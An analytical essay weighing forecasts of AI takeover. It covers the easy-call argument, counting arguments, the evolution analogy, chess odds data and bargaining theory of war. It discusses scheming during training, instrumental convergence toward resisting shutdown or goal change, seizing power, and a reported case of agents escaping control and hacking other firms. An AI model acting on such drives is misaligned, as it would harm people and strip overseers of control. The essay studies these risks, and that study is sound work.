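# Can the transition to a world dominated by superhuman intelligence be peaceful? The case for and against confident predictions

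## What the question asks, and the answers on offer

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. If one succeeds, much of the power people now hold over the world may pass to machines, or to whoever controls them. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree with one another and with economists and philosophers about whether that change could happen without violence, and about how confident anyone can be in an answer.

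Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are close to certain of catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, wrote in a discussion under Leong's 2024 post on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AIs and people will probably compromise, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than trade. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nobody can know. He wrote in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that "radical agnosticism is the correct response."

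The argument about superhuman AI predates the technology, but AI is now getting closer to the abilities it concerns. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) learned to do hours of software work unaided, and that Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation-state. They also report that in July 2026, agents that had escaped control inside OpenAI hacked other companies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. A November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic led Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, to suggest early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence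 if nobody slows development.

### What would count as peaceful

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes two descriptions from it: a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and one that is "smarter than humanity collectively." Predictions of easy conquest rely on the second, higher standard. A machine that met only the first could outperform each person individually and still lose a fight against eight billion people with other machines on their side.

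The *transition* is the period in which most effective power passes from humans to AI systems, or to people who depend on them. Effective power belongs to whoever makes the decisions that are actually carried out, even if someone else is legally in charge. The transition could begin before superintelligence exists, if governments and firms hand most real decisions to much less capable systems. It could also begin years afterward, because a superintelligence could in principle work under firm human control for that long.

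A *peaceful* transition is one without large-scale killing or the forcible seizure of power. A bloodless coup by machines is not peaceful, because the machines still take power by force. A catastrophe without any fighting also fails the test if it kills people on a large scale. MIRI's *The Problem* describes one in which self-replicating industry spreads so quickly that its waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, killing people as a by-product. If machines talk a population into giving up power, the transition is peaceful by this definition, though many would call it a disaster.

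*Disempowerment* is humans' lasting loss of the ability to shape what happens to them, with or without violence. Extinction is the extreme case.

These definitions leave three questions about any forecast: whether there is violence, who ends up with power, and whether the outcome is good for people. Answering one doesn't answer the others.

| Outcome | Large-scale violence? | Who holds power afterwards | How people fare |
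|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by force | Yes | AI systems | Everyone dies |
| Conquest with survivors | Yes | AI systems, or a few people who command them | As the victor chooses, from oppression to comfort |
| Voluntary handover | No | AI systems | Well |
| Slow loss of influence | No | AI systems, and institutions that run on them | Open: people may be rich or destitute |
| Shared rule | No | Humans and AI systems together | Depends on the terms, which people help to set |

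The column on power deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the humans who control superintelligence could also take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists this as a danger separate from takeover by AI. Most readers take *peaceful* and *violent* to describe relations between machines and humanity, but the transition could be violent and leave almost everybody else powerless even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

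Forecasts often combine different outcomes in one probability. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop his readers from going about life normally. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the passage, in which the 20% includes death, enslavement, and collateral damage such as a major war. This estimate is reasonable for judging how worried to be, but it can't be compared with someone else's estimate of extinction, and it gives no separate figure for who would hold power.

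A dispute about the word *disempowerment* shows why this matters. In the paper that Leong posted, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that the term covers two very different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and are safe; in the other, they live in perpetual poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the first world acceptable and more or less the default, and thinks that showing one of the two will come about doesn't show that the outcome will be bad. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction, and agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly.

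Barnett's complaint is fair, but share of income is a poor measure of power. People with 1% of a vastly larger economy might keep courts that enforce their rights and a vote that changes policy. Or they might live on an allowance that the machines could cancel at any time. Their standard of living could be the same in both cases, but in the second they would have lost the ability to shape what happens to them.

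### What "dominated by AI" leaves open

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding points out that the phrase could mean several things. The "AI" might be advanced machine-learning software, brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains), or humans who stay in charge while gene technology and implants gradually make their own intelligence mostly artificial. In the last case, the transition would hardly be a conquest of humanity by something else.

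"Dominated by" is just as broad. Vinding distinguishes how much power a ruler has from how the ruler uses it. A democratic government is mostly in power in its country, and an AI system with the same authority would be mostly in power too. Even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power, so "AI in power" can describe anything from a majority role in an elected government to control limited only by physics. Some regions might also make decisions roughly as democracies do now, and others as autocracies do. Vinding thinks such variety is especially likely if civilisation spreads through space, where distant parts would eventually lose all contact.

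Vinding rejects two further inferences. That AI will one day dominate doesn't imply that the change will come soon or suddenly; it could take decades or centuries. And fast progress, if it comes, doesn't imply that one system or a few will hold the gains, since a whole economy of machines might grow together. Vinding gave sudden change a low probability, citing trends in computer hardware and economic growth. That part of his essay looks less convincing now. Jurkovic argues that AI's ability to do AI research is advancing faster than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found extreme when it came out. But Vinding's logical point still holds, because the speed of the change, the concentration of the gains and the style of rule are separate assumptions, and a forecast of war or peace usually needs all three.

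### Misalignment and instrumental convergence

An AI system is *misaligned* if it has goals that differ from those its makers or humanity would want. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning because it keeps steering towards won positions whatever its opponent does. A modern system gets whatever goals it has from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than from engineers writing them in by hand. MIRI distinguishes two ways this process can go wrong. The makers may choose a target that leaves out things people care about, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. Or they may choose a good target but get a system that pursues something else that merely went along with high scores during training, which is a failure of *inner alignment*. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected for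 reproduction and produced people who crave sugar and fat, a craving that served its purpose until junk food was invented. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Barnett points out that people are at best partly aligned with strangers, so calling a system misaligned doesn't establish how it would treat anyone.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. A system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill can't do so if it is switched off, so staying on helps. If someone gives it a new goal, the ball will probably stay where it is, so resisting the change helps too. More energy, money and computing power give the system more options. Control over other agents also helps, because they may get in the way, and humans in particular could build a second superintelligence with different aims. None of this requires malice, just as the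 chess program Stockfish, in MIRI's example, captures pieces because captures help it win. If the claim is right, a forecaster can predict that a capable system will find power useful without knowing its final goal, which is why so many pessimistic arguments start from this claim.

The claim shows that power is useful to have, but not that seizing it is the best way to get it. That depends on what the system would have to give up to try, how likely the attempt is to fail, and how much the system could get by working, buying and bargaining. Dung went further and argued that because disempowering humanity would serve so many misaligned goals, a misaligned AI that is able to do it will try. Barnett objected that the same reasoning would apply to powerful countries, many of which have goals unlike their neighbours' and don't set out to conquer the world. Dung replied that he had in mind an agent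 that acts as a single unit, cares nothing for anyone else's welfare, and is strong enough to win. Such an agent would plausibly try. Dung conceded that the behaviour of a less unified or not wholly indifferent agent is hard to predict. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is about whether real systems will resemble the agent Dung described.

### Degrees of belief, and what they are conditional on

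A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives a credence of 0.2 to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about twenty of them occur. Nobody can check calibration on the transition itself, because it will happen at most once. At best, we can look at a forecaster's record on other questions and ask whether the skill carries over.

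Differences between probabilities near 100% are larger than they look. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. That is odds of 199 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a 90% chance, and it makes the chance of survival one-twentieth as large. A forecaster who is well calibrated at 99.5% is wrong about once in every two hundred such predictions.

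Before comparing two numbers one has to know what each assumes. A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens first, and an *unconditional* one gives the probability outright. Write D for the death of everyone and B for the building of superintelligence with present methods. Then

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B) + P(not B) × P(D | not B),

where P(D | B) means the probability of D given B. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares concerns P(D | B) alone. It applies to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques," and they add that the situation is not hopeless, because people can still prevent B. A reader could accept that thesis completely, think it unlikely that anyone will build such a machine this century, and expect humanity to survive.

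Soares has also given an unconditional forecast. He agreed on a podcast that there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, but said he doesn't think the end is inevitable (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The two remarks are consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that he puts P(D | B) at 0.95, where B now means that someone builds the machine early enough to kill everyone within the decade, and that he ignores other causes of death. P(D) then exceeds 0.5 only if P(B) exceeds about 0.53. Someone who agrees with him about the danger but puts P(B) at 0.1 would put P(D) below 0.1.

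MIRI's leadership uses yet another condition, putting extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. This figure has to account for the chance that superintelligence never arrives even without such a response. If other causes of extinction are negligible, MIRI must therefore assign more than 90% to superintelligence being built and more than 90% to its killing everyone once built. Conditional forecasts are also awkward tests of judgement, because if a treaty stops superintelligence from being built, nobody will ever learn whether the forecast was right.

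Finally, calling an outcome possible, probable or nearly certain makes three different claims. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a remark that Wennerberg also quotes. Both statements are alarming, but a person could agree with either and still expect to survive.

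The three claims also need different support. A single coherent story is enough to show that a catastrophe could happen, as long as nobody can rule out any of its steps. Showing that one probably will happen also requires weighing such stories against the ways things could go well. Near-certainty requires ruling out almost all of those ways, including ones nobody has thought of. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's 99.5% premature on roughly these grounds, arguing that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking power, or how the world will change before anyone builds one.

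## Predicting the end without predicting the path

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a forecaster doesn't need detailed knowledge of machines that nobody has built to be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. They think some endpoints are *easy calls*, which a forecaster can make without knowing how events will reach them. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what kind of software it will be, or how it would defeat people. Those are *hard calls*, because small changes in circumstances could change the answers.

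Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of outcomes that can be predicted without knowing the path to them. You will almost certainly lose the lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes. A novice can foresee the result of a game against the chess program Stockfish, but not the program's moves. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their statement of the principle that in half of physics, "we know where almost all paths lead." Quirk also searched their book for the phrase "easy call" and found humanity's extinction by superhuman AI among the examples.

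The inference has a simple form. Write E for an endpoint. Then

P(E) = the sum of P(path) over every path that ends in E.

A forecaster who has no idea which path the world will take can still be sure of E if the paths that end elsewhere have a very low combined probability. The number of paths doesn't matter. Suppose someone can imagine a thousand routes to extinction and only one to safety. If the thousand have a combined probability of 0.3 and the one has 0.7, safety is more likely. Whether the forecast is justified therefore depends on how the probabilities were estimated.

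### What fixes the probabilities

In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, there are N = 13,983,816 possible combinations. Let p(t) be the probability that you pick combination t. The machine gives every combination the same chance, 1/N, whatever you picked, so

P(win) = the sum over all t of p(t) × 1/N = 1/N,

because the p(t) add up to 1. Your theories and whims drop out of the answer, but only because someone built a machine that is indifferent to them. If the machine favoured low numbers, a forecaster would need to know how people choose. The strong prediction comes from knowledge of the machine, however much uncertainty there is about everything else.

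Physics also supports the prediction that the ice cube will melt. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from its molecules, assigns equal probability to every microscopic arrangement with the same total energy. Melting a 20-gram cube in water at about 77 °C raises the total entropy by roughly 5 joules per kelvin, so the melted arrangements outnumber the frozen ones by a factor with more than 10²³ digits. Each frozen arrangement would have to be vastly more probable than each melted one to offset that difference, and more than a century of measurements on heat and gases supports equal probabilities.

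The probabilities for Stockfish come from its record of play. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the program a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. Under the Elo system, which chess players use to compare strength, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. Stockfish's 818-point lead over the best human gives it an expected score of about 0.99. Its lead over a novice is much larger, so its expected score is even closer to 1.

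Nothing like this exists for the goals of a trained superintelligence. There is no drawing machine to inspect, no law that assigns weights to goals, and no record of earlier superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares have to get the probabilities from premises about how training works and what follows from it. They argue that superintelligence built with today's methods will have goals its makers didn't intend (U), that people flourishing won't be part of the best way to achieve those goals (H), and that the system will be able to kill everyone whatever precautions people take (W). The probability of extinction by this route is then

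P(U) × P(H | U) × P(W | U and H).

The product can exceed 0.9 only if every factor does. If the factors are equal, each has to be above 0.965.

Civilisations also differ from ice cubes in that they can respond to forecasts about themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a ground for hope. In the passage of their book that Quirk quotes, they write that the many people who once expected nuclear war to destroy everything soon were wrong "about humanity's ability to decide not to die." A decision not to build superintelligence wouldn't refute their conditional thesis, but people can also act after the first dangerous systems exist, by retraining them, restricting them or setting other systems to watch them. Extinction is an easy call only if nearly all of those responses would fail as well.

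### The analogy with evolution

The argument that a superintelligence would have unintended goals relies on a comparison with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people with cravings that once served it but no longer do. In this comparison, training corresponds to selection, the training score to reproductive success, and a superintelligence with vast new options to modern humans, who can invent contraception and ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares say that aliens watching our ancestors millions of years ago would have found it extremely hard to predict ice cream.

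That is probably true, but an alien who understood hunger could have predicted that people would like food rich in fat and sugar, such as ice cream. The alien would have missed the details but got the general direction right. So the example shows that training can miss its target, but not by how much, or whether a miss of that size would be fatal. Quirk also doubts that an AI will be creative enough to invent new options for itself, as people invented ice cream. But a superintelligence is by definition better at inventing things than the best human inventors, so this doubt has little force against it.

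A more serious objection is that training changes a network directly, while natural selection changes a brain only through the genome. Modern training uses *gradient descent*. For each of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, the procedure works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have made the right output more probable. It then adjusts all the parameters at once in the helpful direction, and repeats this for batch after batch of data. Selection changes the genome, the genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns most of what it knows during its lifetime. If a child develops a taste that is bad for reproduction, selection can't correct it in that child's brain.

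In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the researcher Quintin Pope uses this difference to argue against the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything selection had prepared for. Pope points out that in evolution, each brain dies soon after it starts learning, and at first almost everything it had learned was lost with it. Human abilities took off when people found ways to pass substantial knowledge to their successors. AI developers already avoid that waste by putting their computing budget into training a single large model instead of spreading it across millions of short runs. If Pope is right, the human take-off had a cause that AI training lacks, so it is weak evidence that AI will have a similar take-off.

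Selective breeding may be a closer match for some kinds of training. Breeders notice unwanted traits and select against them, and over many generations this has produced dogs that are good company for people. But dogs don't understand the breeding programme and are less intelligent than their breeders, so the comparison may not hold for superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but think the difference makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, they note that evolution had to fit everything it learned about building a person into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. A complete guide to when betrayal is advantageous wouldn't fit into a handful of genes, so selection took a shortcut and produced people who really are good friends,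 at least some of the time. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly, which leaves room for a massive number of separate conversational patterns. The shortcut is therefore less necessary, and gradient descent can produce a system that behaves like a friend in every situation it meets in training without being one.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to develop kindness because humans did. It also shows a limit of the gradient-descent reply. Gradient descent corrects outputs, so it can't distinguish a friendly system from a calculating one if both give the same outputs throughout training. Direct access to every parameter therefore helps only where the difference between good and bad goals affects the score.

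But the answer changes the kind of argument being made. The original argument generalised from the one case we have of a selection process producing general intelligence. The amended one relies on a theory about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and MIRI's statements about that seem to conflict. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that deep learning resembles evolution in finding "minimally viable simple solutions first", and that this is why trained systems end up with crude substitutes for the intended goal. The page on the book's website argues that evolution favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, and that this is why AI won't end up with anything like human friendship. Both claims can be true, since a preference for simplicity comes in degrees. But if the resemblance and the difference both lead to pessimism, the pessimism must rest partly on something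 else. Some critics go further and say that no observation could count against the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a second run of evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not produce human values again, and that biologists are still exploring guesses about how those values arose. If so, we can learn little from the one run we can observe about the range of results that such processes produce. That supports the claim that a trained AI's goals are hard to predict, so predicting them is what the book calls a hard call. To make a bad outcome an easy call, one needs to show that almost all the goals the AI might end up with are bad.

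### Counting goals

Those who argue that almost every outcome in the range is bad usually do so by counting possible goals. A superintelligence could have an enormous variety of goals, and very few of them call for a world in which people thrive. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A system whose goal is energy, proofs or some strange kind of stimulation can get more of it by using the matter and land that people need.

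*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that partial success doesn't help much, and gives several examples of near misses. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. These examples aren't predictions. They are meant to show that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target and that most near misses are unpleasant.

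The efficiency argument assumes that the system pushes its goals to the limit. For an AI that wanted as many proofs as possible, every field of wheat would be a wasted site for a computer. An AI that wanted a thousand good proofs a year, or that had many modest aims and no strong view about the rest of the world, could leave the wheat alone. Whether training produces the first kind of system or the second is an open question about training. The number of conceivable goals doesn't answer it. (Even a system of the first kind has to consider what removing people would cost, and whether a winner would spare the loser is a further dispute.)

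More fundamentally, a count of goals gives a probability only with the help of an extra assumption. The usual one is the *principle of indifference*: if you have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, give them equal probability. It works for a fair die, where the symmetry of the object gives a physical reason for the equal shares. It works badly where nothing about the subject says what counts as one possibility. Suppose that we know nothing about an AI's main goal, and we list the options in different ways:

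| How we list the possible goals | Options | Options in which people flourish | Probability that people flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flourishing; anything else | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| People flourishing; knowledge; its own reward; making some object | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same four, with knowledge split into 10 subjects and objects into 100 kinds | 112 | 1 | 0.009 |
| The same four, with flourishing split by which of 195 countries' customs the AI prefers | 198 | 195 | 0.98 |

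The AI is the same in every row. Someone who finds the third row natural will be a pessimist, and someone who finds the fourth natural will be an optimist, but neither has learned anything about machines. The third row divides the bad outcomes as arbitrarily as the fourth divides the good ones. The fine division looks like a trick in the fourth row, but we notice it less in the third because we are used to lists of strange objects a machine might try to make.

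Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known attack on this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that trained AIs will probably scheme, meaning that they will behave well during training in order to gain power later, because so many different goals would give them a reason to. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that trained networks will fail on new data, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed, and the reasoning treats each function as equally likely.

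A small example shows how badly the count can fail. Suppose a network has learned every training example in a yes-or-no task and now faces 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer them, all consistent with the training data, and only about 1.5 in 10¹⁷ of these get at least 90 right. Yet networks routinely do that well when the data have a pattern to learn. Gradient descent, the network's design and the data together favour some functions over others by an enormous factor, which the count leaves out.

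A defender of the counting argument can repair it by counting parameter settings instead of functions. Training starts from a random setting and moves towards settings that score well, so it is more likely to find a function that many nearby settings produce than one that needs a precise arrangement of parameters. Counting settings is much closer to what physicists do with ice, and it helps explain why networks generalise at all. But nobody can yet tell from a highly capable system's parameters what goal it would pursue, so the share of well-scoring settings whose goals leave room for people is unknown and could be tiny.

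Belrose and Pope's title is about as strong as their argument justifies. The argument removes a piece of evidence for doom but provides none for safety. A network that correctly answers new questions of a familiar kind has generalised well in one sense, but several different motives could produce the same answers, so correct answers don't settle what it would do once it could overpower the people asking.

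Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the argument from the number of possible goals. They grant that nobody has to load every human value into a machine separately, because a system could have the single goal of doing what people mean. Alignment would then be no harder than getting the system to care about that goal, however many values humans have. They still call the idea a pipe dream for systems that engineers grow by gradient descent and don't understand, particularly if companies are racing one another. They may be right, but their reason is now entirely about training methods and haste. Readers have to judge that reason directly to decide how confident to be, because the number of possible goals doesn't bear on it.

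### Playing against a stronger mind

The chess comparison best supports the last premise, that a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this prediction as "a very easy call". They expect a superintelligence to use weapons based on technology that people don't know is possible, just as the Aztecs didn't know that guns were possible. They don't say which technology, because they can't predict it any more than a novice can predict Stockfish's next move. Many separate routes could lead to victory, and only one has to work. Quirk doubts that a superintelligence would choose to destroy us but accepts that it could.

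Stockfish also shows that a player can win without being perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes blocked positions in which one side has extra pieces that can't do anything. A person sees immediately that the game is a draw, while the program keeps reporting a winning advantage until its search reaches the rule that ends the game. Stockfish still beats everybody despite such blind spots. An AI's failure at some task that children find easy is therefore a weak reason to expect to beat it in a fight.

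But a stronger mind's win is easier to predict in chess than in the world. Chess has fixed rules that both players know, and a good program can calculate the consequences of a move without experiments, whereas a new weapon has to be built and tested. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They say that nobody can predict the specifics of some complex systems "no matter how clever you are", yet they expect a superintelligence to rapidly invent custom life forms and self-replicating factories. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because an AI could steer a complicated system by watching and correcting, as a pilot steers through turbulence without predicting each gust. But that takes time, which gives people a chance to notice. However, the lack of fixed rules also gives a stronger mind options it wouldn't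 have in chess, such as persuading its opponent's supporters to change sides.

The aims of chess players are also opposed by design. One player's win is the other's loss, so no result is better for both than playing on. Stockfish always plays to win because its goal is to defeat its opponent. Treating a superintelligence and humanity as opponents in a chess game assumes that the AI's goals leave no room for people, which is one of the things the argument has to establish. The comparison can support a claim about who would win a conflict, but it can't show that there will be one.

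In an ordinary chess game both sides start with the same pieces, but a new AI would start with no army, no power stations and no legal right to own anything, while humans have all three. Chess offers some evidence about unequal starts, because strong players have long given *odds*, starting with a piece missing to make the game fair. When an amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. This seemed to show that enough material beats any amount of intelligence.

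Stockfish, however, plays as though its opponent were another Stockfish, so it doesn't set traps that a perfect player would avoid. Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, trained versions of it to play with pieces missing, using networks that imitate human players as opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports how these versions did against club players and masters in slow tournament games with prize money at stake. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of three fast matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world.

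| Piece missing | Human opponents | Thinking time for the human | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
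| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14 to 2 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even less) | Match drawn |
| Two knights | Amateurs in Jerusalem, some aged 12 or 13 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |

In the Jerusalem games, the engine moved at blitz speed on one home computer and played up to twelve games at once. The five people who beat it when it played without a rook all had accuracy scores of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some who scored above 90% lost. The engine keeps the position so complicated that a person eventually overlooks something. Anyone who had judged from the queenless Stockfish how large a handicap superhuman skill can overcome would have been far too optimistic about the human's chances, because Stockfish's makers had never prepared it to play with missing pieces.

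These results don't show that intelligence always wins. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games, with its engine missing a rook, an international master rated about 2400 would score even. At blitz, the same engine comfortably beats the world's best grandmasters. The project estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points to the human, which suggests that people would do much better in a slow conflict than in a fast one. The size of the handicap matters too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects online games at larger handicaps and warns that they overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning get bored and leave while people who keep losing stay for another try. In the discussion there, someone who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess reports beating the engine within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights,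 which left it too few pieces to create enough complications.

There is a handicap at which the better mind stops winning, and it is larger than most chess players would have guessed a few years ago. But chess results don't show how large humanity's advantage would be when a conflict began. An AI caught early on a few servers might be worse off than an engine with only its king, while an AI to which governments and companies had already handed their power stations, factories and weapons would have no handicap. People might also have other capable machines on their side, which no human player in Jerusalem was allowed. The prediction that humanity would lose is close to an easy call if superintelligence means a system that is smarter than humanity collectively and has had time to gather resources, but it is a hard call for the first system that outperforms individual experts.

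### Arguing for the claim and arguing for 90 per cent

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, distinguishes arguing for the book's claim from arguing that one should be over 90% confident in it. Good reasons for each premise are reasons to take extinction seriously and perhaps to expect it, but confidence above 90% leaves almost no room for error in any premise or in how they fit together.

If a reader finds each of the three premises persuasive and gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the product is 0.51. This reader agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on every point and thinks extinction is slightly more likely than not. Raising each probability to 0.95 gives 0.86, still short of 90%. The easy-calls argument was supposed to justify the extra confidence by making the details irrelevant, as they are for the ice cube. But the ice cube's details are irrelevant because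 physics has already fixed the weights, and people disagree about the weights here.

The other easy calls in the book don't help much in judging this one. Many look safe in hindsight, such as the prediction that later chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens. A list of predictions that came true can't show how often equally easy-seeming ones failed. Yudkowsky and Soares do include one failure. When an airliner broke up over Czechoslovakia in 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die, but she survived. They offer her survival as a reason for hope. It also shows that even a call with a long record behind it can go wrong, and this one has no such record.

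MIRI is unusually confident even among AI safety groups. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer groups, and being told "moral clarity." He adds that most people in AI safety, including himself, are uncertain and confused. But one can be clear about what to do without being certain what will happen, and the book's practical advice holds even if the chance of disaster is well below 90%. Quirk thinks the world shouldn't build superintelligence whether that chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that readers who can't tell whether the main argument survives its critics can at least see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine." The arguments about evolution, goals and chess support this weaker claim.

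## Why rivals usually settle, and when they fight

Rivals who want land, energy or money can usually both do better by settling than by fighting, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. If both could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that division beforehand and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) built a theory of war on this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides didn't find a settlement that both would have preferred, not just why a leader might expect to gain from fighting.

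The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what their opponents will do, and have roughly human-level power. They could fight without a government of their own by rebelling inside existing countries, as one side in a civil war does. Goldstein accepts that most conflicts end without violence, but sees a substantial risk that the usual causes of peace would be absent between people and such systems.

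### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's land and energy. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of the prize whoever wins. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). A deal gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p(1 − d). B prefers it if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as saying that x is less than p(1 − d) + d. So both sides prefer to war any deal in which

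p(1 − d) < x < p(1 − d) + d.

This set of deals is the *bargaining range*. Its width is d, so it exists whenever war destroys anything at all. (Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from war, not the most that B would concede. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, has the correct limits.)

If the sides are equally strong and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, then p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize is better for both than war. Now suppose A is an AI that would win with probability 0.99 in a war that destroys only 1% of the prize. The model still predicts peace, but A's share would be between 0.9801 and 0.9901, which leaves people with about 1% to 2%.

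Whether 1% is enough to live on depends on how much AI has enriched the world. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when a peaceful bargain leaves people at least as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/s to recover their old standard of living, so 1% is enough when s is 100. But bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if the talks failed, and that can be less than they had before AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for people and no longer needs their labour will agree to a share that restores their old standard of living only if they could destroy a larger fraction of its output than the share they need. When s is 100, they would have to be able to destroy more than 1%. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that the fraction people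 could destroy falls as AI becomes more capable.

The prediction of peace assumes that the two sides roughly agree on who would win, that the prize can be divided, and that neither side is too fond of gambling. An AI that cared only about having the whole Earth would turn down any split. Powell points out that even then the sides could toss a coin for the whole prize, weighted to match their chances in a war, and save what the war would destroy. This fails because nobody can make the loser hand the prize over. The main explanations for war between rational opponents are therefore disagreement about strength and a lack of trust in promises.

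### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A thinks its own chance of winning is 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A won't accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize, and B won't concede more than 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.52, so they fight. No deal is possible if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. Misjudged odds can therefore lead to war much more easily when the war would be less destructive. If it would destroy only 1% of the prize, a difference of just over one percentage point is enough.

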